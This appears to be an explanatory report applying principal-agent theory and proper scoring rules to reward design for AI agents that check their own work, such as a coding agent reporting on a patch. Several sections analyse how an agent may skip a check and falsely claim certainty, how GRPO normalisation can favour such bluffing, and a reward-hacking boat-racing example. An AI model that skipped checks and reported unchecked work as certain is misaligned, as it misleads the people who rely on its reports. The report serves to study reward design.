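# Rewarding an agent for finding things out: principal-agent theory and the grading of AI agents

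## Hidden effort, hidden findings and the grading of AI agents

Principal-agent theory is the part of economics that deals with delegation. A principal sets the pay for a task and an agent does it, but the principal cannot see everything the agent does or knows. Most of the theory is about agents who produce something, but a smaller branch is about agents who find things out, such as analysts, forecasters and consultants. Developers who train AI systems face a problem much like the one in that smaller branch. They want a system to check its work before reporting on it, but the reward for its work may be the same whether or not it checked.

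### The investor and the analyst

In the standard case, an investor hires an analyst to look into whether a project will succeed. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, put the events in this order. The investor announces a payment rule. The analyst then decides whether to do the research, which has a fixed cost. If he does it, he alone sees the result, and his probability that the project will succeed moves from a prior (what he believed before) to a posterior (what he believes after). If he does not, he keeps the prior. Either way he reports a probability, which need not be the one he believes. Once the project succeeds or fails, the investor pays him according to the report and the outcome.

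The investor cannot see whether the analyst did the research (hidden effort) or what it showed him (hidden findings). If she could watch him work but not learn what he found, she could pay for the work, and an analyst with no stake in the project would lose nothing by reporting honestly. If she could see his findings but not his work, she could pay for findings, since a probability that differed from the prior would show that he had done the research. She still could not tell a diligent analyst who found nothing from an idle one. When both effort and findings are hidden, an analyst who did no research can report the same 75 per cent probability as one who spent a month on the company's accounts.

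Economists usually call hidden action moral hazard and hidden information adverse selection, and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies both terms to AI systems. Adverse selection does not quite fit the analyst, because it normally refers to what an agent knows before any contract exists. The analyst has no private information at that point, and he will acquire it only if the payment rule makes the research worthwhile for him.

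Asking for the evidence does not always help. In *Delegation of Investment Decisions, and Optimal Remuneration of Agents*, Lindbeck and Weibull (2017) point out that the investor may lack the expertise or time to judge the evidence, and that the agent may have reasons to suppress or distort it.

This example uses numbers from *Contracts for acquiring information* (Clark and Reggiani, 2021). An investor can buy a safe asset worth 5, or a risky one worth 10 if its price rises and 0 if it falls. The chance of a fall is two in three. Knowing only this, she values the risky asset at about 3.33 and buys the safe one. If an adviser could find out for certain which way the price will go, she would get 10 one time in three and 5 otherwise, or 6.67 on average, so perfect research is worth up to 1.67 to her. But if she pays the adviser a flat fee, he will not do the research if it takes any effort.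 He will tell her to buy the safe asset and be right two times in three, so his idleness will be hard to detect from his record.

### Experts and workers

In the textbook model of hidden action, the agent's effort changes the odds of a good result. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give an example with three levels of effort. Doing nothing costs the agent nothing and brings the principal nothing. Moderate effort costs him 1 and brings her either 1 or 7, with equal chances. Greater effort costs him 2 and brings her 7 five times in six, and 1 otherwise. She cannot see which level he chose, but a 7 is evidence of greater effort, so she pays for it. Paying 3 for a 7 and nothing otherwise is just enough to make him choose the greater effort. That choice leaves him 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 on average, the same as moderate effort (1.5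 − 1 = 0.5), and the model assumes that he settles a tie in the principal's favour.

The analyst's research can change his belief about whether a project will succeed, but not the project's chance of success. If that chance is one in three before the research, it is still one in three afterwards. His belief doesn't change on average either, because his possible posteriors, weighted by how likely he is to reach each of them, average out to the prior. Zermeño Vallés (2012), in *Essays on the Principal-Expert Problem*, calls this kind of agent an expert, whose effort goes into information that somebody then uses to make a decision, as opposed to a worker, whose effort goes into output.

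Suppose the investor copies the worker's contract and promises the analyst a bonus if the project succeeds. The project's chances are the same whether or not he investigates it, so the bonus gives him no reason to investigate. If the project goes ahead only on his advice, the bonus also does harm, because it gives him a reason to recommend the project whatever he finds.

The investor has an advantage over the worker's employer, because the expert learns something before anyone sees the outcome. Zermeño Vallés argues that a contract should use that interval by letting the expert choose among several pay schemes after his research. In his example, a gambler hires an expert on a basketball game between the Celtics and the Lakers. The best contract lets the expert choose between a payment only if the Celtics win and a payment only if the Lakers win. An expert who did no research has to choose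 on the prior alone. The investor who pays by report and outcome also offers a menu, but a longer one, since each probability that the analyst might report amounts to a different bet. More generally, Zermeño Vallés says that the contract must give the expert a decision of his own for which the information is relevant. A flat fee does not do this, and neither does a contract that always pays more for one recommendation than for the other. In Lindbeck and Weibull's model, the agent gathers no information under either contract.

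### How a grader trains an AI agent

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that works in steps and can call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, often several times, and the attempts differ because it picks its words partly at random. A grader gives each attempt a number, the reward. The grader can be a test suite, another program, a second model or a person. An update then adjusts the parameters to make the behaviour in higher-scoring attempts more likely, and the cycle starts again.

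*In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when an agent looks things up, the training update counts only the text the model produced, not what the tools returned. Training therefore acts on the model's decision to call a tool and on what it does with the answer.

Training resembles a contract because it makes high-scoring behavior more common, so after many rounds the model may act as if it had compared the payoffs. The model isn't paid and doesn't have to want the reward for this to happen. How closely real models fit this description is disputed.

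The grader often has little to go on besides the end product. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) describes the typical reward in this kind of training as centred on whether the final answer is correct, with a hard limit on the number of tool calls. A grader of that sort can mark the answer, but it does not have the probability that the model would have assigned to the answer, and it cannot tell a lucky guess from a confirmed result.

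An AI agent's effort is less hidden from the designer than the analyst's is from the investor, at least when that effort consists of tool calls. The tools usually run on machines that the designer controls, so a log can record that the agent ran a test, and some reward rules use such records. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), which trains models to work on images through code, splits the total reward into an outcome reward, a process reward for the steps taken at each turn, and a penalty for cost. But rereading the code carefully involves no tool call, so the log doesn't record it. The findings also stay hidden even with a perfect log, because the log contains the tool's output but not what the model concluded from it.

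### The patch example

In one example, a coding agent has just written a patch, a small change to a program that should repair a fault. The agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the patch working, and seven in ten patches like this one do work. The agent has to report on the patch, and it can first run a check that shows for certain whether the patch works. Running the check reduces its reward by 0.05 units. The check has a 0.7 chance of moving the agent's probability to 1 and a 0.3 chance of moving it to 0, so the average is still 0.7. The grader later finds out whether the patch works, from tests that the agent cannot see, but does not know whether the agent ran the check. In the simplest version, the agent cannot repair the patch even if the check shows that it fails.

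Here the designer takes the investor's role and the agent takes the analyst's. The state, which is the fact being reported, is whether the patch works. Suppose the grader gives 1 for a patch that works and 0 for one that does not, and ignores the report. As with the bonus for a successful project, checking only lowers the agent's expected reward, from 0.7 to 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65. An agent that skips the check and always says "it works" will be right seven times in ten.

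The ban on repairs matters a lot here. If the agent could fix the patch after a bad result, it would be partly a worker, and even this crude reward might then make the check worth the effort.

### Why a check has a price

The analyst's research takes hours that he would rather spend otherwise. A model in training has no such disincentive unless it is part of the reward, so the designer has to impose the 0.05 as a penalty on the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) or the time that a check uses.

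Designers have a good reason to charge. According to *CARE-PO* (2026), a paper on making tool calls more economical, the result of each call stays in the text that the model processes again at every later turn, so one unhelpful call adds cost and delay to all the turns that remain. A survey, *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), describes a method that builds a penalty for tool use into the training objective in order to cut redundant calls without losing correct answers. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) gives an explicit formula:

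penalty = α × max(0, n − B) / B

Here n is the number of calls the agent made, B is a budget, and α sets how severe the penalty is. With illustrative values of α = 0.2 and B = 4, the first four calls incur no penalty and the fifth incurs a penalty of 0.05, the figure used in the patch example. The penalty for a check therefore depends on how many calls the agent has already made, which a single figure of 0.05 leaves out. Under a hard cap, no call is penalized, but a call used for checking is no longer available for the task itself.

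A badly chosen penalty on tool calls can stop an agent from checking at all. *CARE-PO* trained a 27-billion-parameter comparison model with a conventional efficiency reward, and partway through training the model collapsed towards making no calls. The comparison was meant to show the advantages of the paper's own method, which did not collapse at any size, so it is not strong evidence of how common the failure is. The cause is also uncertain. An economist would suspect that the penalty had come to outweigh the benefit of the calls. *Learning When Not to Act* raises another possibility, that strong penalties early in training may discourage a model from trying tools, so that it never learns when they help. In that case the model would avoid calls even when their benefit outweighed the penalty, and introducing the same penalty later in training might be enough to fix the problem, whereas the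 economist would reduce the penalty.

### From delegated expertise to reward functions

Clark and Reggiani describe *Delegated Expertise* (Demski and Sappington, 1987) as the first study of optimal incentives for acquiring information. The paper separates a planning phase, in which the agent gathers information, from an implementation phase, in which he chooses what to do. Choosing costs the agent nothing, but the principal can infer something from the outcome about how well he planned. A principal who wants to reward planning will therefore make the agent's pay depend on the outcome, and the agent will then choose with his pay in mind. Lindbeck and Weibull describe the result as a tension between getting the agent to gather information and getting him to use it in the principal's interest. Zermeño Vallés later found that the tension can disappear if the state is revealed whatever the decision,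 provided that the expert can choose his pay scheme separately from the decision he recommends. Before that, Osband (1989), in *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, derived contracts for a forecaster whose expertise the principal does not know.

The comparison with AI came from the theory of incomplete contracts, a related part of contract theory. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts never do, because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and a court cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, and that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system with the points in a boat-racing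 game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

The unverifiable fact is the gap on Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's list that matters most for checking. They translate it into AI terms as a learning problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. The patch agent seems closer to the original legal meaning, because the designer would like a term that reads "report only what you have checked", but the grader cannot tell whether the agent kept to it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also borrow a warning from economics about jobs with several parts. Schools that pay teachers by test scores get more test preparation and less of the teaching that tests do not measure. Rewarding an agent for patches that pass could similarly make it less careful in reporting on them.

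The comparison has its limits, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield name two. People bring their own interests to a job, whereas an AI agent's goal comes from its designer. They think that this difference shrinks in practice, because a conflict of interest returns as soon as the reward function departs from what the designer values. The second limit is harder to get around. A person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract does not mention, since law, custom and the fear of a bad name supply the missing term. A robot that earns a reward per box will not. An analyst who never opens the file risks his reputation even under a flat fee, and the patch agent risks only what the grader scores. (Language models learn from a great deal of human writing and may bring some of these norms with them, which was less of a consideration in 2018.)

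Contract theorists now count AI agents among their applications, but they do not always have training rewards in mind. When Dütting and colleagues discuss paying an AI agent, they mean what a customer pays for the service, which could depend on results instead of on the number of tokens. For someone designing a training reward, the economics raises two questions. The first is whether the constraints are the same. An analyst can turn the job down, and he cannot pay a fine larger than his savings, but it is not obvious that a model in training resembles him in either respect. The second is whether the remedies still work when the reward acts through updates to a model's parameters instead of through a person's response to a contract he has read.

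## The two conditions a reward must meet: honest reports and worthwhile checks

To get an agent to check its work and report truthfully what it found, a reward rule must meet two conditions. First, once the agent has formed a belief, reporting that belief must earn at least as much as any other report. Second, the check must raise the agent's expected reward by at least enough to offset the effort it takes. Economists call these conditions incentive constraints, and a reward rule can satisfy either one without the other.

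The state x is 1 if the patch works and 0 if it fails. The agent believes the patch works with probability q and reports a probability r, which may differ from q. A scoring rule S(r, x) sets the reward for each combination of report and state. In the patch example, the prior p is 0.7 and the cost c of the check is 0.05.

### Honest reports

An agent with belief q that reports r can expect to earn

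q × S(r, 1) + (1 − q) × S(r, 0)

The rule is proper if, at every belief q, no report earns more on this calculation than r = q. It is strictly proper if every other report earns less. *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions* (Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston, 2010) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a reward that weather forecasters would not want to game.

The quadratic rule, S(r, x) = 1 − (r − x)², is strictly proper. If the patch agent reports its true belief of 0.7, it earns 0.91 when the patch works and 0.51 when it fails, or 0.79 on average. If it claims to be certain that the patch works, it earns 1 or 0, or 0.7 on average. An agent with belief q has an expected reward of 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)², so misreporting its belief lowers its expected reward by the square of the difference between the report and the belief.

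Under the rule 1 − |r − x|, which also gives higher rewards to reports closer to the state, any agent that thinks success more likely than failure does best to report 1. If the agent believes the probability of success is 0.7, an honest report has an expected reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a report of 1 has an expected reward of 0.7.

Properness depends on the agent caring only about its expected reward and having no stake in what happens after the report. Liu and Saona show that an analyst who dislikes risk may shift his report towards one half under the quadratic rule, because his reward then varies less. A coding agent would have a stake in what happens after the report if reporting a failure led to more work that counted against its reward. Fang and colleagues show that a principal can often offset such a stake by adjusting the scoring rule, but she has to know how large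 it is.

### The best reward at each belief

Both conditions are easier to handle with one more function. Let V(q) be the most that an agent with belief q can expect to earn, using whichever report is best for it:

V(q) = the maximum over r of [q × S(r, 1) + (1 − q) × S(r, 0)]

On a graph with the belief q on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis, each possible report r gives a straight line from S(r, 0) at q = 0 to S(r, 1) at q = 1. V at each q is the height of the highest line there. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, describe the same picture in terms of contracts, where the lines are a menu of bets and the agent picks the best one for its belief.

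Such a curve is always convex: a straight line (a chord) joining two points on it never passes below it. For any belief between two others, the best report has a straight line that meets V at that belief and is no higher than V at the two outer beliefs. The chord between the outer points is therefore at least as high as V in the middle. This argument requires only that the agent has a best report at each belief, so it holds even if the rule isn't proper.

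What properness adds is that the honest report's line is always among the highest. This leads to a complete description of proper rules, named after McCarthy and Savage. A rule is proper exactly when there is a convex function V such that, for every report r,

S(r, 1) = V(r) + (1 − r) × V′(r)

S(r, 0) = V(r) − r × V′(r)

Here V′(r) is the slope of V at r. (If V has a corner there, any slope between those on either side works.) In the picture, the designer draws the tangent to the curve at r. The reward is the tangent's height at the right edge if the patch works, and at the left edge if the patch fails.

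If a rule is proper, the line for report r touches V at r and is nowhere above it, so it must be a tangent. Conversely, suppose a designer uses the tangents of a convex curve V as rewards. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so an agent with belief q cannot earn more than V(q), and it earns exactly V(q) by reporting q. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other report earns strictly less, so the rule is strictly proper.

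For the quadratic rule, V(q) = 1 − q(1 − q), which equals 1 at q = 0 and q = 1 and falls to a minimum of 0.75 at q = 0.5. Its slope at r is 2r − 1, and substituting this into the two formulas gives back 1 − (1 − r)² and 1 − r².

McCarthy published the characterisation in 1956 for a finite number of outcomes, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) generalised it using convex analysis, and Gneiting and Raftery extended it further in 2007. In practice, the characterisation lets the designer choose a curve instead of a table of rewards. Any convex curve will produce honest reports, so she can choose its shape for another purpose, such as making a check worthwhile.

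### When a check covers its cost

An agent that skips the check keeps the prior and can expect at most V(p). An agent that runs it will reach one of several posteriors, and at each posterior q it can expect V(q). Checking is therefore worthwhile if

(average of V over the posteriors) − V(p) ≥ c

The left-hand side is the gain from checking. In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, Chen and Yu (2021) call it the information gain and point out that it measures how strongly V curves over the range in which the agent's belief can move. It is never negative, because after checking, the agent can still make the report it would have made without the check. The condition allows equality because Papireddygari and Waggoner's agent runs the check when it is indifferent.

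A check that settles the matter moves the belief to 1 with probability p and to 0 with probability 1 − p. On the graph, its gain is the vertical distance at the prior from the curve up to the chord joining the curve's two ends. A less informative check, such as one with posteriors of 0.6 and 0.9, has a shorter chord that lies closer to the curve. Economists use V-shaped rules with the corner at the prior to make the distance as large as possible.

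In the patch example, the quadratic rule's chord is flat at 1, and its curve has height 0.79 at the prior of 0.7. The gain from checking is the difference, 0.21, which equals the prior times its complement, 0.7 × 0.3. After subtracting 0.05 for the check, an agent that checks expects 0.95, against 0.79 for one that does not.

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) splits the quadratic rule into a part with V(q) = q² and a part that depends only on the state. The first part alone has a gain of 0.7 × 1 − 0.49 = 0.21, so the second contributes nothing. Any payment that depends only on the state affects neither condition, provided that the agent cannot change the state, because the agent receives the payment whatever it does. For example, if the quadratic rule also included a bonus for working patches, the gain would still be 0.21.

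The pass/fail reward that ignores the report consists entirely of such a payment. Its V(q) = q is a straight line, so the chord coincides with it and the gain is 0. *Uncertainty and Denial*, a paper on how people value information, sets out the general result from decision theory that information is worth nothing to a decision-maker exactly when it cannot affect the decision. (The paper also notes that people often want such information anyway.) Under pass/fail, an agent that cannot repair the patch has no decision left that affects its reward.

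### What repairs change

Suppose instead that the agent can try to repair a fault, but only after the check has revealed it, and that the repair succeeds with probability f at no further cost. Under the same pass/fail reward, skipping the check still earns 0.7. Checking earns 0.7 + 0.3f, because three patches in ten are faulty and the agent repairs a fraction f of them. The gain of 0.3f covers the check's cost of 0.05 only if f is at least 1/6. An agent that repairs half of the faults it finds gains 0.15 from the check, while one that repairs a tenth of them gains 0.03 and will not run it.

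Papireddygari and Waggoner's general model covers cases like this, in which the agent gathers information and acts on it, and no one else sees it do either. In one example, a television producer can pay for market research before she chooses between two scripts. There is a 70 per cent chance that the research will show that subscribers prefer a woman in the lead. If it does, the first script has an 80 per cent chance of being a hit and the second has a 50 per cent chance. Otherwise the chances are 40 and 30 per cent.

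The first script is more likely to be a hit whatever the research finds. If both scripts cost the same to make, a bonus for a hit gives the producer no reason to do the research. Suppose instead that the bonus is 1 and the first script costs her 0.2 more. Without research, she picks the first script, since it improves her chances by 0.24 on average. With research, she switches to the second script whenever the first would improve her chances by only 0.1. Switching saves her 0.2 in cost and loses her 0.1 in expected bonus, a net gain of 0.1. This happens three times in ten, so the research is worth 0.03 to her. If the first script cost only 0.05 more, she would never switch, and the same research would be worth nothing. A reward for results therefore gives an agent a reason to check only to the extent that she would profit from acting differently after a bad finding.

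### Honesty without checking, and checking without honesty

A reward can meet the honesty condition without making checks worthwhile. An agent that gets a flat reward of 1 whatever it reports loses nothing by being honest, so the rule is proper, though not strictly proper. But the agent also has nothing to gain from a check.

Chen and Yu point out, as do Liu and Saona, that even a strictly proper rule may reward the agent too little to make a check worthwhile. If the quadratic rule is multiplied by one fifth, honest reporting is still the best choice at every belief, but the gain from checking falls from 0.21 to 0.042, which is less than the check's cost of 0.05. The multiplier has to be at least 0.05/0.21, or about 0.24. Even the full quadratic rule rewards a weak check too little. The check with posteriors of 0.6 and 0.9 has a gain of only 0.02, because under this rule the gain equals the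 variance of the posteriors.

*lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a version of this point for the logarithmic rule, which pays b × ln(r) if the patch works and b × ln(1 − r) if it fails. The rule is strictly proper for any positive b. The gain from a check is b times the mutual information between its result and the state, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, so b acts as the price of a unit of information. A perfect check at a prior of 0.7 supplies about 0.61 units, so b must be at least 0.08 to cover the check's cost.

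Under the rule 1 − |r − x|, the agent will run the check, because V is 0.7 at the prior and 1 at both ends, a gain of 0.3. But the rule does not make an honest report the agent's best choice at every belief. This does no harm as long as the check is perfect and the agent always runs it, because the agent is then certain. If the check leaves some doubt, or if the agent skips it because it takes too much effort on a particular task, the agent will report a guess as a certainty.

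| Reward rule | V at 0 | V at 0.7 | V at 1 | Gain from a perfect check | Honest at every belief? | Covers a cost of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat payment of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes, but not strictly | No |
| Pass/fail, no repair | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | Yes, but not strictly | No |
| Quadratic | 1 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.21 | Yes, strictly | Yes |
| One fifth of quadratic | 0.2 | 0.158 | 0.2 | 0.042 | Yes, strictly | No |
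| 1 − \|r − x\| | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | No | Yes |

If a rule has a large gain but rewards dishonest reports, its designer can convert it into a proper rule with the same gain. Under 1 − |r − x|, an agent reports 1 if its belief is above one half and 0 if it is below. The designer can instead give each honest report the reward that the agent's best dishonest report would have earned. The new rule pays 1 if the outcome that the agent called more likely occurs, and 0 otherwise. V and the gain of 0.3 stay the same. This is an example of the revelation principle, which *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (2023) uses to show that a principal loses nothing by considering only proper rules.

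The converted rule is not strictly proper, however. Reports of 0.6 and 0.9 earn the same reward, so an agent gains nothing by saying which one it believes. Li and colleagues regard this as a minor problem, because mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule makes the combined rule strictly proper and barely reduces the gain. With nine parts of the converted rule to one part of the quadratic, the gain is 0.291. The problem may be larger for a trained model, since a tiny difference in reward may be hard to learn from when rewards vary a lot between attempts.

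### Skipping the check and faking its result

An agent that skips the check can still report r = 1, as if the check had come out well. Economists call this a double deviation, because the agent departs from what the principal wants in both its effort and its report. A designer who tests for one kind of misconduct at a time can miss it.

Suppose the rule is 1 − |r − x| and the check costs 0.35 instead of 0.05. An agent that runs the check has no reason to lie about the result, and it can expect 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. That is more than the 0.58 it could expect if it skipped the check and honestly reported 0.7. But it could expect 0.7 if it skipped the check and claimed certainty, so it will do that.

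Under a proper rule, an agent that has reason to check rather than skip the check and admit it also has reason to check rather than skip and lie. This is because V(p) is the most an uninformed agent can expect from any report, including a faked one, and the honest report achieves it. Under the quadratic rule, with the cost of checking back at 0.05, the agent can expect 0.95 if it checks, 0.79 if it skips the check and admits it, and 0.7 if it skips the check and claims success. It could also imitate a diligent agent by reporting 1 seven times in ten and 0 otherwise. No grader could tell the two apart from their reports alone, but the faker's reports would match the state only 58 per cent of the time, so its expected reward would be 0.58. All of this requires the grader to learn the state eventually.

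*Brave New Data* (2026) has a similar result for a richer setting, in which the agent starts with some information and can also acquire certificates that support its report. There, too, a single incentive condition rules out every combination of false reporting and altered effort.

The checking condition has to hold against every alternative the agent has, including a cheaper check, so ruling out the faker is not enough. Suppose a quick test costs 0.01, never fails a good patch, and catches two thirds of the bad ones. Under the quadratic rule its gain is 0.1225, or 0.1125 after the cost, so the agent still does better with the full check, which gains 0.16 after its cost. If the designer cuts the rewards to a quarter of their size, the full check's gain of 0.0525 just covers its cost and leaves the agent less than 0.003 ahead. The quick test leaves it about 0.02 ahead, so the agent will run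 that instead.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Buying Opinions*, study an agent who can choose any kind of research, at a cost that depends on how far it moves his beliefs. They find that the principal can write a contract under which he does exactly the research she wants and reports it honestly, as long as pay can depend on the true state. She does this by setting the differences between payments to match his costs, so she needs to know those costs. Clemen (2002), in *Incentive Contracts and Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, also concludes that a decision-maker needs substantial knowledge of an expert's costs to set the right incentive, which he sees as an argument for keeping experts in-house. A reward designer is better placed because she sets the penalty for a tool call herself, but she may not know how much a given check would tell the model.

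When the principal doesn't know the agent's costs, Fang and colleagues suggest that she make V equal to her own value for each belief. The agent will then gather information only when it is worth more to her than it costs him. For example, the investor choosing between the safe asset worth 5 and the risky one worth 10 or 0 could pay her adviser nothing if he recommends the safe asset. If he recommends the risky one, she could pay him 5 when its price rises and charge him 5 when it falls. Perfect research is then worth 1.67 to him, the same as it is worth to her, and he will do it whenever it costs him less than that. But if his research is good and not perfect, he will sometimes recommend the risky asset and be wrong, so he must be able to pay the 5.

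## Limits on payment: what binds an employer and what binds a reward designer

So far the principal could set any payments she liked. Economists usually limit her by assuming that payments cost her money, that the agent can refuse the job, that his pay cannot fall below some floor, and that he dislikes risk. They also assume, in her favour, that she can commit to the rule she announces. The limits on payment bind a reward designer less than an employer, so her problem is easier, but not by as much as it first seems.

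### What the limits do to an employer's bill

Suppose a firm asks a human tester whether a patch works, with the same prior of 0.7 and checking cost of 0.05 as in the patch example. If the firm could watch him, it would pay him only 0.05 for checking, which economists call the first-best cost.

The firm can't watch the tester work, so it has to pay for correct reports. If it can't fine him either, the cheapest rule that gets him to check pays 0.071 when he correctly reports that the patch works, 0.167 when he correctly reports that it fails, and nothing when he is wrong. A tester who checks earns 0.10 on average. One who always says "it works" earns 0.05 for no effort, so the firm has to pay a tester who checks at least 0.05 more than his costs, or he will guess. The firm therefore pays twice the first-best cost.

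If the firm now takes 0.05 off every payment, a wrong report brings a fine of 0.05. The differences between the payments stay the same, so the tester has the same reasons to check and to be honest. But guessing now earns him nothing on average, and checking earns exactly what it costs him.

Whitmeyer and Zhang prove a general version of this. If the agent cares only about his average pay and the principal can set negative payments, she can buy, at its first-best cost, any research that stops short of complete certainty. Inducing effort and honesty restricts only the differences between payments within each state. She can still choose the level of pay in each state, and can lower it until the agent has no surplus.

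Their result holds even if the agent has two chances to leave, one before he starts and one after he sees what he found. In one of their examples, the agent has another job worth 0.65 to him, and the contract asks for research that moves his belief from 0.6 to either 0.25 or 0.75. The research costs him 0.105 and his expected pay is 0.755, which leaves exactly 0.65, so he seems willing to do it. But he can get about 0.66 by doing about a quarter as much research, reporting only if his belief rises (to about 0.77), and taking the other job if it falls (to about 0.52). The principal can prevent this at no extra cost by shifting pay between the two states. By contrast, an ordinary worker who could leave after seeing his output would keep a surplus.

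When pay has a floor (limited liability), the principal can still reach the first-best cost if the research is modest or cheap, or if the agent has a good alternative job. A good alternative helps because she has to pay him well anyway, so she has something to deduct when he is wrong. Otherwise she overpays, as the firm did. If the agent dislikes risk, any research costs her more than first-best, because it pays off for him only if his pay depends on the outcome, and he wants compensation for that uncertainty.

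### Which limits remain in training

A reward is a number, and the designer can give as much of it as she likes. She does use up computation on each check, but the amount does not depend on the size of the reward. So the tester's surplus of 0.05, which doubles the firm's bill, would not matter to her. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, a floor on payment makes research more expensive but still possible, so a designer could tolerate one.

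She doesn't really face a floor in any case. Rewards can be negative, and in one widely used training method the zero point has no effect at all. The method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It compares a group of attempts at the same task and converts each one's reward into a score called an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

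The update makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and attempts with negative ones less likely. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that a constant added to every reward cancels out. The tester's two rules, with and without the fine, differ by a constant 0.05, so GRPO would produce the same updates from both. If something fixes the distance between the highest and lowest reward, that may still restrict the designer.

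A model in training cannot turn a task down, but it can do as little as possible, so the reward for the shortest attempt plays the same role as the pay a worker could get in another job. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) examines rewards that penalize wrong answers for their length. When every attempt in a group is wrong, the shortest gets the best score, and the paper finds that such groups push the model towards zero-length answers. It attributes this to advantages that grow without limit as the lengths become nearly equal. That can't be quite right, because dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps any advantage from exceeding the square root of one less than the group size (about 3.9 in a group of sixteen). But the division does give a difference of a few tokens as much weight as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one, which may be enough to cause the damage.

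It matters that an employer can commit to a payment rule, because an analyst who expects her to change it after reading his report has no reason to work. Whitmeyer and Zhang mention a milder form of the problem in baseball, where scouts get a bonus if a player they recommended makes it to a team. The club's choice of players therefore also determines what it owes its scouts, and the bonus may distort that choice.

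In training, a program applies the reward rule and the update follows automatically, but designers do change rules during a run. *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on shortening models' reasoning, describes several methods that set the length penalty according to the model's current accuracy. A worker who saw that good results led to tougher targets would hold back, but a model that learns only from attempts already scored has no obvious reason to, unless it knows enough about its own training to anticipate the change.

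### Risk

A cautious agent may misreport what it believes to make its pay more certain. Liu and Saona consider an analyst who believes a project will succeed with probability 0.75, and whose pay follows the quadratic rule multiplied by 100. If he reports 0.75, he gets 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. If he reports 0.5, he gets 75 whatever happens. A sufficiently cautious analyst will report 0.5 to get the certain 75. Under the utility function they assume, the two reports are about equally attractive to someone who values an even chance of 100 or nothing the same as a certain 26.

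Caution also limits what higher pay can achieve. In another of their examples, research moves the analyst's belief from 0.5 to either 0.25 or 0.75, and he gets 1 if the outcome he called more likely occurs and 0 otherwise. An analyst who doesn't mind risk will do the research at any cost up to 0.25. A moderately cautious one will accept slightly more, up to 0.263, because research makes his pay less of a gamble. As his caution increases further, the highest cost he will accept falls towards zero. If the investor multiplies all the payments by ten, the analyst who doesn't mind risk will accept ten times the cost, or 2.5. Liu and Saona's formula gives a limit of just under 1 for the moderately cautious analyst, and no multiple of the payments would raise it above 1.

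Reinforcement learning usually maximises expected reward, so a model in training should behave like the analyst who doesn't mind risk. The designer can also impose penalties and spends no money on rewards, so training looks like the favourable case in Whitmeyer and Zhang's theorem. If so, a designer whose agent skips its checks could multiply the rewards until checking was worthwhile.

### Why larger rewards may not help

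Multiplying the whole reward does not change the agent's choices, because it also multiplies the deduction for a check. If the patch agent's reward is a score for its report minus 0.05 for the check, multiplying the reward by ten raises the deduction to 0.5. Liu and Saona similarly note that restating all payments in a different unit of money rescales the costs too, and so leaves the agent's choices unchanged.

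GRPO cancels any factor common to all the rewards. Suppose the model makes four attempts, writing a patch in each and reporting on it under the quadratic rule. In two attempts it runs the check and receives 0.95. In the other two it claims certainty without checking, and receives 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. The average is 0.725 and the standard deviation is 0.419, so the advantages are 0.54 for each attempt that checked, 0.66 for the lucky one and −1.73 for the unlucky one. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the average and the standard deviation also increase tenfold, and the advantages don't change. To change them, she has to change the ratio between the gain from checking and the charge for it. With a charge of 0.5, for example, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0, and the attempts that checked have an advantage of zero.

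*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the division is meant to make tasks with different reward ranges comparable. But it can also defeat a scoring rule. Suppose the patch already exists and all four attempts report on it. Again, two check and two claim certainty without checking.

| | Reward with check | Reward for unchecked claim | Standard deviation | Advantage of attempts that checked | The same without the division |
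|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch works (7 in 10) | 0.95 | 1 | 0.025 | −1 | −0.025 |
| Patch fails (3 in 10) | 0.95 | 0 | 0.475 | +1 | +0.475 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.70 | | −0.4 | +0.125 |

Checking earns 0.95 on average and bluffing earns 0.70, but GRPO would push the model towards bluffing. When the patch works, the attempts differ only by the charge of 0.05, and dividing by the standard deviation inflates that difference until it counts as much as the whole unit that a bluffer loses when the patch fails. Working patches are more common, so the net effect favours bluffing. This would still happen if the charge were a hundred times smaller or the reward for accuracy a hundred times larger. By the same arithmetic, an unchecked claim of certainty beats an honest unchecked report of 0.7, so this learner would move its report towards 1, whereas the cautious analyst moves his towards one half.

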